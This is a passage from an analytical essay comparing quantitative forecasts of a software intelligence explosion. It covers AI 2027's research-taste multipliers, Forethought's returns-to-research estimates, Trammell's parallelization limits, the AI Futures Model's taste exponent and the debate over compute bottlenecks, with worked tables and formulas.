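| Distribution of experiment values | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
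|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from zero to twice the average | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Lognormal, moderate spread | 3.4 | 8.2 | 17 |
| Power law with index 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 28 |

For the exponential distribution, the expected best of T is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T times the average. Each tenfold increase in T adds about 2.3 times the average, so the returns to taste diminish steeply. Under a power law with index 2, an experiment is a quarter as likely to exceed any given value as to exceed half that value. The expected best is then about √(πT)/2 times the average, and each tenfold increase in T multiplies it by about 3.2. Lifland's draft uses lognormal distributions for its quantities, and these lie between the two cases at large T. The row above uses a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, so one experiment in six is worth more than 2.7 times the median.

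The exponential and the power law give almost the same result at T = 10. If the median researcher has T = 1, the best researcher needs a T of about 14 under the exponential, or about 13 under the power law, to get 3.25 times as much from each experiment. No survey of human researchers could detect that difference. A superintelligent AI researcher, two more such gaps above the best human, has to get about 34 times the average. It would need to pick the best of about 1,500 ideas under the power law, which sounds feasible for a large population of AIs, but the best of about 450 trillion under the exponential. The multiplier of 250 is therefore plausible only if a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest.

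Researchers disagree about how much skill at choosing experiments can help. One of Forethought's five interviewees thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law. Another thought that skill at choosing them has an upper limit, because results are noisy and past experiments give little guidance on what to try next. Two of the five estimated that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10% to 15%, and two others estimated a factor of at least two and perhaps four or five.

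The draft probably overstates the value of taste in one respect, by assuming that a team always recognises the best of its T candidates. Real researchers have to guess, and the more candidates they compare, the more likely they are to pick one that merely looks good. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach was promising but did not find time to develop it, and the published multipliers do not use it.

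### Objections and replies

The most direct criticism of the multipliers came from Steve Newman, who had earlier questioned how Davidson's model treated quality, writing as snewman. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, he praised the work as forthright and thorough but pointed out that most of its guesses build on one another, so the result deserves much less confidence than any single guess. He also thought that speedups of up to 2,000 amount to "pricing to perfection". AI research includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and a few that are hard to speed up would limit the overall speedup, as in the basic bottleneck formula.

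Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. Suppose implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. The bottleneck formula then limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses experiments that are each ten times as valuable, researchers make ten times the progress while implementing them at the same slow pace. Higher-quality choices can therefore raise progress above the limit on gains from speeding up the other tasks. Newman accepted that better choices could compensate for some slow steps, but he denied that progress is simply the product of how well each activity goes.

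Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a different answer in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher by definition does everything in AI research at least as well as the best people, so no activities are left for humans to do slowly. Newman conceded that his point about bottlenecks had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones, and agreed that the remaining dispute was mostly about the human-only years. An *AI 2027* co-author agreed that estimates made this way, like most plans, are probably too short.

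Greenblatt thought compute was the serious obstacle, and that the important question was how much more a better researcher could get out of a fixed amount of it. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best one. Under the forecast's rule, that figure makes a superintelligent AI researcher 100 times better than the best human, compared with about 10 times based on the survey. He considered another factor of 100 reasonable because he saw no sign of a slowdown within the human range. But the best-of-T calculation shows that a slowdown could begin just above that range with no sign of it within the range.

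The small survey is harder to defend. Its respondents were eight friends of the forecasters, giving their impressions of a hypothetical company. Forethought also recruited its five interviewees through professional contacts, and said they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited differences in pay as evidence that the best researchers are far better than the median. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts pay at about $50,000 a year for postdocs and more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers, but calls vast differences in skill the "naive explanation" for the gap. Small differences in skill can lead to huge differences in pay, because a company with a billion dollars' worth of compute could afford $30 million for someone who made it just 3% more productive.

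The best-known critique of *AI 2027*, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concerns the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland told AXRP that he had changed that forecast's model in response to some of titotal's points, but he rejected the view that such exercises have little value. He and Kokotajlo take a similar position on their takeoff forecast. In a note added in December 2025, they wrote that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

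In the same interview, Lifland named the human-only years as the method's biggest weakness. Researchers have some sense of how much their best colleagues outperform the typical one, but it is hard even to pose the question of how long people would take to build something far better than themselves. Kokotajlo made the first of these estimates, and Lifland roughly extrapolated the others from it. By 2026, Lifland's median for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence had grown from about one year to two, and he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

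## Counting a smarter researcher as more researchers (2025 to 2026)

*AI 2027* estimated how long people would need to build each new level of AI, using very little data. That same spring, the research organisation Forethought instead estimated r from historical records of how fast the number of AI researchers has grown and how fast software has improved. But these records describe research fields that gained people, and forecasting the effect of smarter AI also requires an estimate of how much greater ability speeds up progress. Forethought therefore converts each gain in ability into its parallel equivalent, the number of extra average researchers who would speed up progress by the same amount.

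### Returns to research in the historical record

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, appeared in March 2025. In its toy example of AI researchers writing papers, the AIs become cheaper to run but not more capable. Eth and Davidson include gains in capability when they turn to real data.

Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs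 that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson's own rough estimate for algorithms in general is 4, because the median algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

All these figures measure only efficiency, but Eth and Davidson thought new capabilities had mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 could do more than its predecessor. They noted that developers are generally much more excited by models like GPT-4. They judged that capability gains might double r, and that improvements after the initial training might double it again. This gave a range of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing.

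### The exchange rate between ability and numbers

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought in August 2025, quantifies capability more explicitly. Suppose a laboratory makes training twice as efficient and uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. It runs as many copies as before, but each is more capable. The paper measures this improvement by how many times the laboratory would have had to double the number of old copies to get the same benefit.

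Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. In the notation used here, θ is 2, so doubling S adds as much as quadrupling the number of researchers. Davidson's 2023 rule for trading ability against numbers would give the same value if it still held above the level of AGI.

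They then made several adjustments to the figure for image recognition:

| Step | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, efficiency only | 1.4 |
| Count capability gains (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

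The adjustment for hardware scale is needed because much bigger computers let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new size, the easiest of which haven't been found yet. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays the same, so the supply of easy algorithms runs out. OpenAI had measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, which avoids this problem, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9.

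The final figure of 1.2 already includes the exchange rate, so it corresponds to θ × r, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. Each step in the table amounts to a multiplication, so the result is always about 0.6 times the exchange rate. The exchange rate of 1.7 from the machine learning experiments would give 1.02, and progress would hardly accelerate. The 2.5 from the productivity studies would give 1.5. An exchange rate below about 1.67 would make progress slow down. The central forecast of an accelerating explosion therefore depends on the exchange rate, which Davidson and Houlden chose by averaging two kinds of indirect evidence.

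They found returns of 1 to 2 when only the cost of running AI improves, but that calculation leaves out the last three steps in the table. Including those steps would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. On their evidence, software progress would probably slow down after full automation if AI became cheaper to run without becoming more capable.

### From the exchange rate to a forecast

The simulation begins when AI has replaced each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. At this point, AI has increased the number and speed of researchers but not their quality. Davidson and Houlden note that AI as good as the company's best researcher, which is the standard *AI 2027* sets for a superhuman AI researcher, would be a much stronger starting point, because they expect the best researcher to be worth far more than 30 average ones.

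Three parameters largely determine what happens next:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, including capability gains | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. One used a formula in which labour and compute contribute equally to research. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8 times, because with λ at 0.6 the exponent falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Multiplying the two gives a total speed-up of 15 times. Surveys of researchers pointed to between 10 and 28, but they chose a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

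The exponent of 0.3, called p, also affects how quickly software progress accelerates. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns including capability gains. At the median values this is 97%, a barely noticeable acceleration. The March paper's illustrations ignored duplicated effort, so progress accelerated much faster in them. With returns of 3, each doubling took 63% as long as the last, compared with 87% when p is 0.3.

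Returns also fall steadily as software approaches its limits. They start at 1.2 and reach 1 a sixth of the way there, after less than two years' worth of recent progress. So in the median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in the number and speed of researchers, and improving quality mainly keeps progress from slowing. If the exchange rate were 1 instead of 2, then from the start each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before.

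The distance to the limits is how much better AI could become on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first AI to automate research would take about 10^28 FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, software could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. They guessed that it could then improve by another four to ten. One reason is that the brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far too few by the standards of language models. AI could also learn from much better teaching material and use learning rules that brains cannot physically implement. These are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden call the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty".

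When all the parameters vary at once, software alone produces more than three years of AI progress within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years in about 20%. A year of AI progress here means what better software and more compute together recently achieved in a year, so three such years require six years of software progress at the recent rate. If AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about a third. *AI 2027*'s median scenario is faster than about 80% of the simulations.

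The simulation tracks only one number for software, so someone has to decide afterwards how much of the gain consists of smarter AI. Davidson and Houlden used Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million times more effective compute would produce. Under that estimate, the company would go from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would be above the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. This gain in ability has already entered the calculation as extra researchers, whereas in *AI 2027* such a gain changes the speed of research through its own multiplier.

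### One standard deviation at a time

A reader of the paper questioned whether it makes sense to count a smarter researcher as more researchers. A few months into an intelligence explosion, AI might be making advances that no number of human-level researchers could make in a month. The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. That person might see easy discoveries everywhere, including ones that look impossible to the rest of us, and other people's past research would be a poor guide to how soon those discoveries ran out. Tadepalli later raised the same problem, using the example of first-year students and Alec Radford.

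Davidson largely agreed with the premise. He expected most of the progress to come from smarter AI, because by then laboratories would have so many copies that more would add little. He also accepted that perhaps no number of average people could equal one genius. But he replied that the method compares gains in ability with gains in the number of researchers only over small steps, where the comparison is reasonable, and then chains the steps together.

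Suppose that progress would be 1.5 times as fast if every researcher were one standard deviation more productive, or if there were three times as many researchers. Davidson assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by another 1.5. Between five and six standard deviations up, progress is ten times as fast, and the model counts each researcher as about 500 average ones. This count only has to produce the right pace, even though hiring 500 times as many average people would never have this effect.

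For that to work, the model needs another unrealistic assumption: tripling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, even when there are already billions of them. This is absurd for literal copies, but it is the right rule for ability if each gain in ability helps as much as the one before. Davidson hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel.

They cancel fully only if all the gains go into ability. If a laboratory instead uses better software to run more copies of the same AI, the model overstates how much faster the laboratory will go. The argument also holds only if each standard deviation above the human range is worth as much as one within it. The best-of-T calculation for *AI 2027* showed how returns could start to diminish just above that range without anyone having noticed. Davidson suspected the opposite. He guessed that going from the tenth-best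 researcher to the best might be worth as much as going from the median to the best, because the most capable researcher alive gets first pick of the discoveries that nobody else can see.

The counts become very large because each extra researcher adds so little. In the *AI 2027* survey, replacing median researchers with the best ones made research 6.25 times as fast. If the pace rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.3, matching that speedup would take about 450 times as many median researchers. A company with 1,000 of the best researchers would therefore count as one with 450,000 median researchers. Nobody has seen a laboratory that large, so the figure can't be checked by observation.

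A better check is to look at how much the model implies greater ability speeds up research, rather than how many extra researchers it is equivalent to. In the model, doubling effective training compute is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers twice, and each doubling of researchers raises the pace of research by 0.3 doublings. The pace therefore grows as effective compute to the power 2 × 0.3 = 0.60, so ten times the effective compute makes research about four times as fast.

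Davidson compared this with a separate estimate, which combined the survey with Greenblatt's view of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. He first got a factor of only 1.5 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Another reader pointed out that he should have used the survey's figure of 6.25 instead of 2.5, which was for a company that already has a mixture of talent. The correction raised the factor to 2.2, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.34 and implies a gap of roughly 200 times in effective compute between the median researcher and the best.

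| Increase in effective training compute | Pace of research, exponent 0.60 | Pace of research, exponent 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 4,000 times | 110 times |

An exponent of 0.34 means an exchange rate of about 1.1 instead of 2. The arithmetic in the earlier table then gives returns of about 0.7, so progress would slow down after full automation. The figure of 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt seems to assume that laboratories spend part of the gain on extra copies and faster thinking. If they spent all of it on ability, research would speed up by more. The reader who found the mistake thought that a factor of four was still compatible with the check, given a reasonable allowance for error. That seems right, but a factor low enough to prevent the explosion is also compatible with it.

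### How much labour smarter AI has to add

By 2026 researchers were stating the assumption more openly. Chan and colleagues call the proportional link between capability and labour questionable. Assuming that link means setting θ to 1. Progress accelerates only if λθ is greater than β, which is equivalent to θ × r > 1.

Chan and colleagues take λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates them for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers in each field to measure research effort. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the break-even value of θ is 1.01/1.40, or 0.72. Progress would then not slow if each doubling of S raised effective labour by at least about 65%, so AI's research ability could improve somewhat more slowly than its efficiency.

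With θ at 1, each doubling of S takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and find that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The same calculation for other values of θ shows how much rests on the assumption:

| θ | Effect of doubling S on research labour | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
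|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Never (progress slows) |
| 0.72 | 1.6 times | Never (the pace stays about the same) |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 months |

Going from 0.8 to 1 changes the result by more than three years, while going from 1.5 to 2 changes it by about two months. Small errors in estimating how valuable ability is in research therefore matter a great deal to someone whose estimate is near the break-even point, but little to someone who thinks ability is very valuable.

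A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas most modellers expect duplicated work to keep λ below 1. The high value affects how fast progress accelerates more than whether it accelerates, which depends on the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden, and β were proportionally lower, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months.

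The estimates of r are also uncertain. The central values for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models are the only field whose entire 90% interval is above 1 (1.07 to 3.21), and the widest of the three intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the estimates could be too high and reasons why they could be too low.

These estimates may be too high because compute was growing quickly in the years the data cover. Some apparent software improvements may really come from bigger computers, or may work only on them. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves performance a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind.

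On the other side, most estimates leave out everything developers do to a model after its initial training. Researchers might also find ways around a shortage of compute, for example by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues also list the irreplaceable genius as a reason r could be higher. In the notation used here, it raises θ, which makes acceleration more likely, just as a higher r would.

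Counting papers or their authors could bias the result in either direction. A count limited to language research would miss some of the effort that produced language models. For example, these models commonly use residual connections, an idea that Ho and Whitfill trace largely to computer vision. A count of all AI research would include a lot of irrelevant work.

Ho and Whitfill also noted that intelligence affects both the input to research and its output. Smarter AI may be a far more productive researcher, which would strengthen the feedback. But if research output is also measured by intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, the measured returns would be lower. A modeller who makes only the first correction will exaggerate the case for an explosion.

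They worried more about compute for experiments. They guessed that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on people. If each input's contribution matches its share of spending, extra labour without extra compute has a third of the effect, and all of their estimates of r fall below 1. The break-even value of θ rises from 0.72 to about 2.2, slightly more than the exchange rate of 2. Davidson and Houlden had already divided their figure by about 2.4 to allow for fixed hardware. Dividing by three instead would have reduced their median returns from 1.2 to about 0.9.

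### Limits to parallel research

All of these calculations allow the number of researchers to grow without limit, and each increase still speeds up progress. Economists developed the law of motion for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity rise by a few percent a year, but a software intelligence explosion could multiply effective labour by thousands. Ho and Whitfill thought it implausible that even infinitely many Alec Radfords could make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

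Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, turns this doubt into an extra condition in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. With a good enough simulator, they could test many changes at once and finish sooner. The available tools therefore limit how much research effort can be useful at any given time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". An example from AI is Anthropic's system for coordinating a team of AI agents on one project.

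The ceiling in AI research has two main causes. First, some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips do not shorten the wait. Second, researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid duplication. This should be easier for AI than for people, since new copies can start with everything earlier copies have learned, and Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

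Growth after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps up with research effort, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, there may still be an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation could make progress much faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. A simple way to model this is to replace E in the law of motion with the ceiling whenever the ceiling is lower. Acceleration then depends on how fast the ceiling rises with S, and a higher θ makes no difference unless smarter AI also raises the ceiling.

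This is awkward for parallel equivalents, which express the value of ability as a number of extra researchers. Once research has reached the ceiling, extra researchers add nothing, so a gain in ability that still speeds up progress is worth more than any number of them and has no parallel equivalent. Davidson can still use the count as bookkeeping, because his defence does not depend on the copies being real. But he would need evidence of how much ability adds at each level, which the growth of human research fields cannot provide. The ceiling could also reduce the initial speed-up, since a factor of 2.8 in the formula comes from literally having 30 times as many researchers.

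Trammell lists smarter AI, with better research taste, among the ways automation could speed up research other than by adding researchers. His argument about parallel work does not settle how far this could go, or whether ability has the same ceiling as added researchers. Suppose a project normally takes ten rounds of experiments and each round takes a week. A larger team that still needs all ten rounds cannot finish in under ten weeks, but a researcher who can predict the results of six rounds, and so skips them, finishes in four. Good judgement can therefore get past a limit that adding researchers cannot. Ability must have limits of its own, though, because the remaining rounds still take a week each and some experiments have results that nobody could predict.

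Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limit on what adding more researchers can achieve. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some point the extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with more capable agents would show whether they keep making progress beyond that point, and how many weaker agents, if any number, could match them.

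## The AI Futures Model: research taste as a separate multiplier (December 2025 to 2026)

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to succeed the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, treats coding and research taste as separate skills and multiplies the laboratory's output of experiments by its taste. This avoids counting a smarter researcher as a number of average ones, which stops making sense once extra researchers add nothing. The AI Futures Project calls the number of parallel workers "a much less natural unit" for gains in quality, and expects better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

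The model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR went through it with two of its builders and posted a summary of the equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and compute produce experiments, and research taste determines how much research progress they yield. That progress raises S, which in turn raises effective compute.

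### From coding labour to experiments

As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off above 100% (at 105% by default), so AI can do all the coding at a finite level of effective compute. AI also becomes more efficient at the tasks it has already taken over. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about one-third. To allow for duplicated effort, the model raises total coding labour to the power λ, which is about 0.5.

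An Automated Coder, running on 5% of the company's compute, would be as productive as the company's human coders are without AI. In the first version of the model, the forecasters estimated the effective compute needed to build one by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. They had to guess how long a horizon would be enough, and their guesses ranged from about three years (Kokotajlo) to about 125 years (Lifland). They also had to guess whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

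Coding labour and compute together produce experiment throughput, X:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour after the discount for duplicated effort, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns, and a is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). The elasticity is 1 when ρ = 0, and when ρ is below 0, a fixed input eventually blocks further progress.

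The median estimate of ρ is about −0.15, an elasticity of 0.87. Lifland told Kwa that he didn't use 0 because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress with the same staff, which he found implausible. Kwa found it less implausible. The forecasters' 90% range for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

### How taste enters

Write Q for research taste, meaning how much a researcher gets out of each experiment compared with the median researcher. The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The best researcher in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7. For someone s standard deviations above the median,

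Q = 3.7^(s/3.1)

so each standard deviation is worth a factor of about 1.5.

AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor, so Q is proportional to effective compute raised to the power m, the taste exponent. Lifland's median for the parameter that sets this slope was 2.1, which is not itself a number of standard deviations per doubling or tenfold increase. In the project's median case, m is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI's taste by 1.35 standard deviations, making it 1.8 times as good. Going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's takes about 200 times the effective compute.

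The forecasters estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar figure, around one standard deviation per tenfold increase, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's exam results and later models' scores in programming and mathematics contests. None of these tests measures research taste, so both estimates depend on AI's taste improving about as fast as its other abilities.

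While people still work on research, the laboratory's taste is the average over everyone who chooses experiments. AI replaces each researcher whose taste it exceeds. With a lognormal distribution, the average rises like this:

| AI's research taste | Laboratory's taste, compared with an all-human laboratory |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the human median | 1.02 times |
| Human median | 1.12 times |
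| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5 times |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.1 times |
| Best human in a thousand | 3.4 times |

Improvements in an AI's research taste barely speed up research while the AI is replacing the weakest researchers. By the time it matches the best researcher, at the Superhuman AI Researcher stage, almost all of the improvement translates into faster research.

The best human is at 3.1 standard deviations. A superintelligent AI researcher is higher by twice that amount, at 9.3, where the formula gives a taste of about 50. At Lifland's slope, getting there from the best human's level takes another 40,000-fold increase in effective compute. The model also caps taste, so the gain from each standard deviation eventually shrinks, though one of the model's builders says the simple exponential is a good approximation around the human range.

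### When better taste is enough

Research effort is taste times throughput, and it drives software progress through the same law of motion as before:

growth rate of S = Q × X / S^β

Suppose AI now does all the research, and that training compute and experiment throughput stay fixed. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, because each doubling of S then improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement. AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity" because it can happen without more coders, copies or chips.

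The ratio of m to β also determines how quickly progress accelerates. Taste doubles after 1/m doublings of S, during which the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m). Each doubling of taste therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and improvements in taste alone do not accelerate progress. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took between 64% and 78% as long as the last, which would require m to be between 1.6 and 2.8 times β. The project attributes most of this difference to lowering its estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

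The median case is close to the threshold, so fairly small changes in the slope reverse the result. These figures keep β at 0.315 and the best human's taste at 3.7:

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold effective compute | m | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 165% |
| 1.35 (median case) | 0.25 | 120% |
| 1.7 | 0.315 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 80% |

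Redwood Research's rough figure is in the first row. The exam results it is based on have wide error bars and could hardly rule out the figure in the third row.

Takeoff can still be fast if the threshold isn't met, because compute grows in the simulations. A larger training run produces an AI with better taste even if S stays the same. When m is below β, the growth rate of S tends towards m/(β − m) times the growth rate of training compute, even if throughput never rises. In the median case this ratio is about 3.7, so if training compute doubled every year, S would eventually double about every three months, until taste neared its limit. More compute for experiments would speed this up. Many simulations without taste-only acceleration therefore still reach superintelligence quickly.

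### Inside or outside the formula

The condition m > β does not depend on ρ. Better taste can still make progress accelerate no matter how severely a shortage of compute limits throughput, because taste multiplies throughput from outside the formula for X. Treating quality as better labour would instead put it inside the formula, alongside the number of workers, and give very different results.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, ρ is −0.2, and both start at 1. If labour becomes ten times better inside the formula, output is

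(0.5 × 10^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5) ≈ 2.8

As labour improves without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. A taste multiplier outside the formula has no such ceiling:

| Gain in quality | Output if quality is inside the formula | Output if quality is outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 10 |
| 100 times | 6 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 24 | 1,000,000 |

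The two positions describe different kinds of skill. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast soon has to wait for a free machine, but a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more using the same machine.

Treating taste as a separate multiplier is still a strong assumption, because it makes better taste as valuable as a large increase in every other input. In the AI Futures Model, a laboratory would need 100 times the coding labour and about 35 times the experiment compute to match a tenfold improvement in taste. Even the best researcher's 3.7-fold advantage in taste over the median is worth about 14 times the coding labour and 7 times the compute.

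An experiment could help decide between the two positions by comparing a better researcher with a worse one at different levels of compute. The better researcher's proportional lead should stay the same at every level if taste belongs outside, but shrink as compute becomes scarce if it belongs inside, because even the better researcher would then spend most of the time waiting. The survey answers behind the model's value of 3.7 can't show which happens.

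### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Most of the argument about compute has concerned what happens inside the formula. Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. It argued that a value this low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) replied by working out what such values would mean for AI research. With equal weights and fixed compute, the highest possible speed is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's:

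| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of between about 2 and 100. He found a ceiling below 10 implausible because he thought trillions of superintelligent researchers could do far better by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every layer of the software. Factories offer few comparable savings. He thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which the bottleneck makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

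Davidson gave several reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. The most important reason for the treatment of quality is that the estimates cover hiring more workers but leave out workers becoming smarter or faster. Davidson therefore assumed a higher ρ, which weakens the bottleneck but leaves quality inside the formula.

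He also argued that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. When S doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments also grows during a software explosion. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow along with the frontier. Davidson responded that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer such experiments by 2025 than ten years earlier, yet software progress had not slowed.

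A reader of Davidson's post objected that the ceiling on research speed in both sides' calculations depends on whether labour and compute are in balance at the starting point, and nobody has shown that they are today. In a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual, the same formula with equal weights would imply that even billions of superintelligences could make research only a few times faster than he does, which is absurd. The reader also said that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human research labour by only three or four.

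In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu derive their two conflicting estimates for AI companies from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, companies shifted spending towards compute, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. The price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, but companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, which gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

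The data can't show which version is right. For lack of anything better, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so they acknowledged that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed.

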